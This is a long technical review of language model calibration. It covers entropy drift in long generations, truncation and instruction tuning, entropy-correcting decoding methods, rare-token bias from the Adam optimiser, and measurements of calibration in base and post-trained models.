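The predictions in the last row come from a simple theory of why models derail. A model has to give some probability to rare tokens because real text contains them. But when it generates one, it continues from a history unlike almost anything in its training data. In the simplified version, tokens that appeared at least twice in training cause no trouble, but generating a token that appeared only once permanently switches the model to a higher-entropy state. If the chance of switching is 0.0002 at each step and the new state has 5 extra nats of entropy, the average entropy is about 0.9 nats higher after 1,000 tokens.

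More training data reduces the problem of such tokens slowly, because new rare tokens keep appearing. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, the probability of generating a token seen only once shrinks in proportion to m^(1/a − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For code, a is about 1.5, so ten times as much data cuts this probability by a little more than half. For the stories, a is about 1.1, and the same increase cuts it by only about a fifth. For Wikipedia, a is just below 1, and the formula predicts no improvement.

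The theory correctly ranks the three datasets by how fast models improve on them, with code fastest, but three is a small sample. The newer models also improve faster on Wikipedia than the theory predicts. Cao, Valiant and Liang suspect this is because developers now finish pretraining on cleaner and less varied data. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for the largest current ones.

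### Truncation and instruction tuning

People rarely see this drift because deployed systems usually reduce the entropy. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) reviews the common sampling methods. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two tokens, while top-p with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three.

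Top-k keeps the same number of tokens however confident the model is. Top-p adapts to the forecast, but can let unlikely tokens back in at high temperatures. Both methods use only the current step's probabilities, so they can't distinguish a harmless rare word from one that would make the rest of the text incoherent.

Truncation also makes the model a worse forecaster of real text. A truncated forecast gives zero probability to tokens that sometimes occur, so its log loss becomes infinite once one of them appears, and it fails the simple test that counts those tokens. Lowering the temperature also worsens the forecasts, but less severely. Cao, Valiant and Liang found that temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced the entropy but raised the log loss. They treat log loss on real documents as a measure of diversity, since a model can only achieve a low loss by giving some probability to everything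 people write.

Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, similarly lowered the entropy and raised the log loss in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and the entropy of the largest models ended up too low. In Llama 3, the calibration error seemed to increase instead, but the researchers suspect a problem with the tokenizer settings. These results help explain how chatbots can write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift. They don't show that the answers are statistically like human text, and the higher log loss suggests that the answers are less varied.

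### Correcting the entropy without raising the loss

In principle, a model can match its entropy to its log loss without losing accuracy. Braverman and colleagues raise the model's probability for each complete text to the power 1 + c, rescale the results to sum to one, and choose the c with the lowest log loss. At that c, the derivative of the log loss is zero, which happens exactly when entropy and log loss are equal. The rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, so they also tried a faster approximation that looks one word ahead. It reduced the perplexity of a recurrent network's long generations by almost 20 points.

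Cao, Valiant and Liang found a procedure that avoids the impossible sum. It changes the probability of each candidate token j to

μ′_t(j) ∝ μ_t(j)^(1 + c_t) · exp(−c_t·F_t(j)),

where F_t(j) is the predicted total entropy of the rest of the text if token j comes next. With a positive c_t, a token that would probably derail the text becomes less likely, while an equally rare but harmless token loses less of its probability. The procedure works backwards from the end of the text.

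1. At the last step, where no future entropy remains, choose the c_t with the lowest log loss on real text.
2. Sample continuations from the corrected model, and use them to train predictors of the future entropy after each candidate token.
3. Move back one step, choose c_t using these predictors, and repeat.

If the predictors are accurate to within a small error, the corrected model's entropy is close to its log loss, and its log loss is no higher than the original model's. The proof replaces real tokens with sampled ones one at a time, so it is a hybrid argument for one test, the negative log probability of the whole text. The future entropy serves as the look-ahead test.

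The procedure shows that the trade-off between stability and diversity isn't inevitable, but nobody could run it as written. It needs a separate predictor for each step and each token, which comes to about 100 million for texts of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. It also fixes only the average entropy, and a model could match that average and still get facts, names or plots wrong in ways that other tests would detect.

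Ahmed and Singh built a more practical version called EPIC. It estimates the entropy of the next few tokens instead of the whole remaining text, and uses a sampling trick so that it needs estimates for only a handful of candidates at each step. In their experiments, EPIC did better than top-k, top-p and min-p (another truncation method) on creative writing, summaries and school mathematics problems. For the writing tasks, another language model judged which output was better. Their proof that EPIC corrects the entropy still averages over real histories, so it doesn't rule out drift after the model has written a long passage of its own.

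### Why the theorem and the drift don't conflict

Cao and Vempala prove that minimising log loss can produce text that passes k-token tests, yet real models trained on log loss drift. The theorem's windows and the drift experiments both start from genuine text, so the starting text doesn't explain the difference. The 1,024 tokens generated in those experiments are a window with k = 1,024.

The theorem covers only tests much smaller than the model. That excludes computing the model's entropy, which requires running the model, but a test small enough for the theorem to cover could still recognise many of the incoherent passages.

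I think the main explanation is that real models are far from the theorem's conditions. For k = 1,024, the theorem allows networks too large to build and running times too long to be practical, and it assumes perfect training. Fixing drift may also lower the log loss very little. If a test of 1,024 tokens has an advantage of 0.5, a difference any reader would notice, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.00006 nats per token. The actual reduction may be larger, but for the model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of derailing, removing the fault lowers the loss by just 0.001 nats. Ordinary training could easily leave such a fault in place while making larger reductions elsewhere.

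Users can also limit drift from outside the model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates a model's error at the current step from the errors already in its history, and notes that occasional checks by a reliable verifier can reset the second kind. For example, a programmer can run generated code after each function and correct it before the model continues. A user's reply helps less, because it adds genuine text but leaves the model's earlier mistakes in the history.

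## What do measurements of current language models show?

Base models pass most of the calibration tests researchers have tried, at least for common tokens and short answers. Post-trained models fail many of the same tests, usually because their forecasts are overconfident. But each measurement covers only a small class of tests, and after post-training it is less clear which outcomes to compare the forecasts with.

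### Pooling the whole vocabulary

Many calibration studies check only the model's most probable token or the letters of a multiple-choice question. *Full-ECE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that uses every probability in every forecast. It sorts the probabilities into bins, such as 0.2 to 0.3, whichever token they belong to. Suppose that over 10,000 steps the probabilities in this bin add up to 1,000, but their tokens appear only 900 times. The bin then adds 100/10,000, or 0.01, to the total error. Each bin is a test that depends on the forecast, and the measure adds up the tests' average gaps.

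Pooling the tokens makes the measurement practical because many tokens appear too rarely to check separately. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared at most ten times. The pooled error of Baichuan-2 7B fell steadily during training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a similar fall in token-level calibration error for models trained on an artificial grammar.

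As with other calibration tests, a forecaster can pass this one perfectly by always predicting each token's overall frequency in the test text. Also, with ten bins, the lowest contains almost the whole vocabulary at every step, so tokens with probabilities of 0.05 and one in a million are tested together.

### Rare tokens and the optimiser

Errors on rare tokens can therefore go unnoticed. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) describes one that comes from the training method. As an earlier section explained, an output layer has no gap on its training text once the gradients add up to zero. Plain gradient descent stops there on average. But most developers train with Adam, which divides each update by a running average of the size of recent gradients and can settle where the gradients don't add up to zero.

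When a rare token appears, its gradient is large. The running average jumps at once, which shrinks the step that should make the token more probable. The average then decays during the long wait for the next appearance, so the many small steps in the other direction count for more. Kar solves a simplified case, in which the token appears at regular intervals and the optimiser is RMSProp, a close relative of Adam. If q is the token's frequency, B is the number of tokens in a batch and β₂ sets how long the running average lasts, the limiting result for rare tokens is

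predicted probability / q = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), where κ = (1 − β₂)/(qB).

The ratio is 0.77 for κ = 1 and only 0.03 for κ = 10. A lower learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the steps in both directions equally.

Kar also trained a small language model on text from a known random source. With β₂ = 0.95, the model trained with Adam typically gave the rarest tokens about 7% of the probability that would match their frequency. Raising β₂ to 0.999 removed nearly all of this shortfall. The effect should be much smaller in large training runs. With four million tokens per batch and β₂ = 0.95, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 80 million. Fine-tuning often uses much smaller batches, so the effect might extend to more of the vocabulary there, but nobody has yet shown it in a large model.

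### Histories that repeat in the training text

Most long histories occur only once in the training text, but some phrases recur often enough to count what follows them. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, made such counts for base models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters from the Pythia family, whose training text is public. A random sample would have consisted almost entirely of unique histories, so Izzo sampled separately by length and number of occurrences, which gave about 84,000 histories.

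The comparison uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It equals the largest gap possible on any test with scores between 0 and 1 after that history. For 20% of the sample, the distance was at most 0.0056, so the model almost exactly reproduced the training frequencies. Agreement generally improved with model size and more training, but differences remained large for many histories.

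Not all of these differences are mistakes by the model. If "mat" followed a phrase both times the phrase occurred in training, its training frequency is 1. A forecast of 0.5 differs from that frequency by 0.5, but it may be the better forecast for new text. Forecasts also depend on chance in training. Izzo found that models trained on the same data with different random starting weights and text order gave different forecasts, though larger models differed less.

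The output layer probably does not cause the rest of the mismatch. Izzo fitted an output layer of ordinary width directly to the sampled frequencies, choosing the best features for each history, and it matched them far better than any of the trained models did. But this fit covered only the sample, while a real model has to fit all its training text at once.

Surprisingly, the models struggled with some common histories that had many plausible continuations. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) offer an explanation in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*. They analyse an output layer that must learn distributions in which k tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible. The number of such distributions it can store is proportional to 1/k. Representing all of them exactly requires at least 2k features, so 4,096 features suffice for k up to 2,048.

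Models also learn more slowly when a history has many likely continuations. Late in training, the excess log loss for a history with k equally likely continuations is roughly k/t, where t is the training time. At the same point in training, the excess loss is therefore about 100 times larger for a history with 100 continuations than for a history with one. Training on only one sampled token at each step adds further noise. Real next-token distributions aren't uniform, but Zucchet and colleagues report the same pattern in models trained on real text.

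A model can thus be well calibrated in the pooled sense and still spread its probability wrongly among many plausible tokens. This matters little to someone who only wants the most likely token, but more to someone who samples repeatedly to get a range of ideas or trains another model on the samples.

### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests cover only one kind of history and a few tokens, usually the letters A to D, but their answer keys supply a clear outcome. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report made the effect of post-training on calibration well known. Its two calibration plots showed that the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, while the post-trained model's did not.

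Newer models show the same effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. The instruction-tuned versions were more accurate than the base models but worse calibrated, both with and without the usual chat formatting.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) studied five model families on four multiple-choice datasets. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter for every question, so their confidence was almost no help in identifying which answers were likely to be wrong.

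### Grouping answers by meaning

A chatbot rarely answers with a single letter, and it can word the same answer in different ways. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" have different token probabilities, so Nakkiran and colleagues measure the probability of each meaning.

For each question, the model gets five worked examples and generates 50 responses at temperature 1, which means sampling from its forecasts unchanged. Each response is then reduced to a short answer, and answers that mean the same are grouped. For mathematics, simple text processing is usually enough. For other questions, and for mathematical answers written as sentences, a second language model extracts the short answer. Outside mathematics, it also judges which answers are equivalent. The share of responses in the largest group is the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers are Canberra, the confidence is 0.7. Among questions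 with a confidence of about 0.7, the largest group should be correct 70% of the time.

This is again a test of outcome indistinguishability, with a whole answer as the outcome. An answer scores 1 if it falls in the largest group. The average score of sampled answers is the confidence, and the average score of answers from the answer key is the accuracy.

To correct overconfidence, a model has to change its forecasts from the first token on. Suppose it begins its answer with "Canberra" half the time, with "It" 40% of the time and with "Sydney" 10% of the time, and half the answers that begin with "It" go on to name Canberra. Its confidence in Canberra is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If answers with this confidence are right only 60% of the time, the loss would fall if the model multiplied the probability of every Canberra answer by 0.643 and then rescaled all the probabilities to sum to 1. The table shows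 how this changes the first-token probabilities.

| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending in Canberra | Factor before rescaling | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.429 |
| It | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.821 | 0.438 |
| Sydney | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.133 |

The factor depends on the third column, so the model must be able to estimate its confidence before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answered directly, but not necessarily when they reasoned first. They made no particular prediction about models trained on rewards, because such training doesn't minimise log loss.

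More than 650 experiments tested this on models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and the factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Base and instruction-tuned models each answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or, for mathematics only, after writing out their reasoning. These are the errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly competition-level problems. An error of 0.02 means roughly that confidence and accuracy differ by two percentage points.

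| Model and answer style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, word or phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, with reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned, word or phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruction-tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, with reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four datasets when they answered directly. Larger or more accurate base models were no better calibrated than smaller or less accurate ones. Other combinations of model type and answering method were not reliably well calibrated, though some individual models were.

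Errors of about 0.95 require almost complete confidence and an accuracy near 5%, so I suspect they partly reflect how these models handled the instruction to answer in one word. Qwen models sometimes reasoned anyway, and the researchers had to discard overlong replies.

Reasoning tended to make base models underconfident. For example, suppose a model reaches the right answer in 75% of its attempts at every problem. The most common of 50 answers is then almost always right, but the model's confidence in it is only 0.75, so the model fails the test with a gap of about 0.25.

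A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B helps to separate the effects of learning to follow instructions from those of learning from preferences. The versions were the base model, the model after fine-tuning on example responses, and the fine-tuned model after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. This fits the theory, because fine-tuning on examples still minimises log loss and DPO doesn't, but the evidence comes from a single line of models.

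The measurement tests only the largest group, so a model could assign badly wrong probabilities to its second and third answers and still pass. It also averages over each dataset, so errors on different topics can cancel.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

Nobody knows the true next-token distribution for ordinary text, but a request can specify one. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 post-trained models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters. It asks each model for a single random number from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, repeats each request 1,000 times, and compares the results with the target. Most of the models sampled poorly.

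The researchers then trained a small add-on to each model in two ways. The first method supplies the exact probability of every next token. For a random whole number from 1 to 12, written one digit at a time, the first digit should be "1" with probability 4/12, because 1, 10, 11 and 12 start with it. After the "1", the model should stop or continue with "0", "1" or "2", each with probability 1/4. The second method trains on numbers drawn from the distribution, using ordinary log loss.

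Both methods worked about equally well, although the second needed roughly ten times as many updates. On 12 kinds of distribution absent from training, the typical distance between the samples and the target fell by a factor of two to four. Changing the temperature couldn't replace the training. Even with the best temperature chosen afterwards for each request, the original version beat both trained versions for only one of the 12 models.

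Some of the skill carried over to requests in ordinary language. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3-14B chose Wednesday about 80% of the time before training and about 40% after, still far from one in seven. The table shows how the method that supplies exact probabilities changed three models' answers to 102 open-ended requests, such as naming a city or an animal. The first pair of columns gives the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability, and the second pair gives the share of distinct answers among 100 samples.

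| Model | First tokens before | First tokens after | Distinct answers before | Distinct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 3.5 | 536 | 10.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 | 63 | 5.8% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.9 | 85.6 | 36.4% | 18.8% |

Llama's results show that a wider choice of first tokens doesn't always produce more varied answers. More variety doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, since a request for "a random city" doesn't specify whether Tokyo should be more likely than a village. On a separate benchmark that rewards answers for being both different and useful, eight of the 12 models improved, but GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 3.8 to 2.2.

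Transfer was weaker when the models wrote multiple-choice questions and had to spread the correct answers evenly over four positions. Most spread them more evenly, but seven of the 12 wrote fewer usable questions after training with exact probabilities. Scores on school arithmetic also fell substantially.

Training on random numbers often improved the models' forecasts of ordinary text. After training with exact probabilities, perplexity on varied documents stayed the same or fell for 11 of the 12 models. For Gemma 3 12B, it fell from 56.6 to 36.3, a drop in loss of 0.44 nats per token. The training may partly undo the narrowing that post-training causes, though the experiments don't establish this.

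### Detectors of machine-written text

A detector is a test that reads a whole passage. Suppose it reads equal numbers of human and generated passages, each 500 tokens long, and labels 90% of them correctly. Its gap is then 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. By the argument from the previous section, at least one look-ahead test on single tokens must have an average gap of at least 0.0016. By Pinsker's inequality, the model's excess log loss is at least about 0.0026 nats per token. Both bounds are small, so a detector can reach this accuracy even against a model whose next-token forecasts are nearly right.

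A simple detector of generated text measures the probability a model assigns to a passage. The drift measured by Cao, Valiant and Liang suggests that this should often work, because long passages from base models tend to be too unpredictable and those from some instruction-tuned models too predictable. A detector tuned to one kind of model could therefore miss text from the other.

The meaning of success also depends on the model. For a base model, success shows an error in the forecasts if the passages continue human-written text and the program samples from the forecasts without truncating them. For a chatbot, it may show only that the chatbot writes differently from most people, which its developers probably intended.

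### Which outcomes should a post-trained model forecast?

A base model learns to forecast the next token of existing text, so it is natural to compare its output with such text. After post-training, there are several possible comparisons, and a model can pass a test that uses one and fail a test that uses another.

| Outcomes | What a model must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Tokens of human documents | Forecast what people write next |
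| Example replies | Forecast what the authors of the examples would reply |
| Correct answers | Give each answer a probability that matches how often it is right |
| Draws from a distribution stated in the request | Produce each result in the stated proportion |

The choice can matter even for a base model. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. A good forecaster of human text should give those misconceptions a fair amount of probability, so it will look miscalibrated against the correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues say they wouldn't expect their results to hold on this dataset.

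Training on rewards, unlike next-token training, supplies no outcome to forecast. Suppose a model can't distinguish between certain questions, and answer A is right for 70% of them and B for 30%. Calibrated sampling, which gives A 70% of the time, is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while always answering A is right with probability 0.7. A reward for correct answers therefore favours putting all probability on A, which log loss would penalise heavily.

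Developers often limit this with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the new model to the earlier one, the best new policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). If A starts at 70%, β is 0.1, and the expected rewards are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for the other answer, the new probability of A is about 99%, which still isn't a forecast of how often A is right.

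### Is lost calibration a defect or a fair price?

Some researchers treat the overconfidence as a fault. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) and *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) both use the base model as a reference for correcting the post-trained model's confidence. Zucchet and colleagues add that a model that samples too narrowly explores less in later reinforcement learning, and that training new models on its output could further reduce variety with each generation.

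The argument for accepting worse forecasts from instruction-tuned models is that users mostly want one good answer. These models are more accurate on the multiple-choice tests above, and someone who asks for the most likely answer gains nothing if the model gives the second most likely one 30% of the time. There is also no reason to expect a model to keep forecasting human documents well after developers have trained it to do something else.

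I think whether overconfidence matters depends on whether anyone uses the model's probabilities. If a program displays the model's confidence or uses it to decide when to ask a person for help, overconfidence is a defect, but it is easy to reduce. Temperature scaling changes the confidence without changing which answer is most likely, so accuracy doesn't have to suffer. When people rely on the samples themselves, for instance to get varied ideas, there may be a trade-off with accuracy. The add-ons that Baldelli and colleagues trained improved sampling but often made arithmetic worse, perhaps because the training consisted of short answers without reasoning. Nobody yet knows how much of that loss in accuracy is avoidable.
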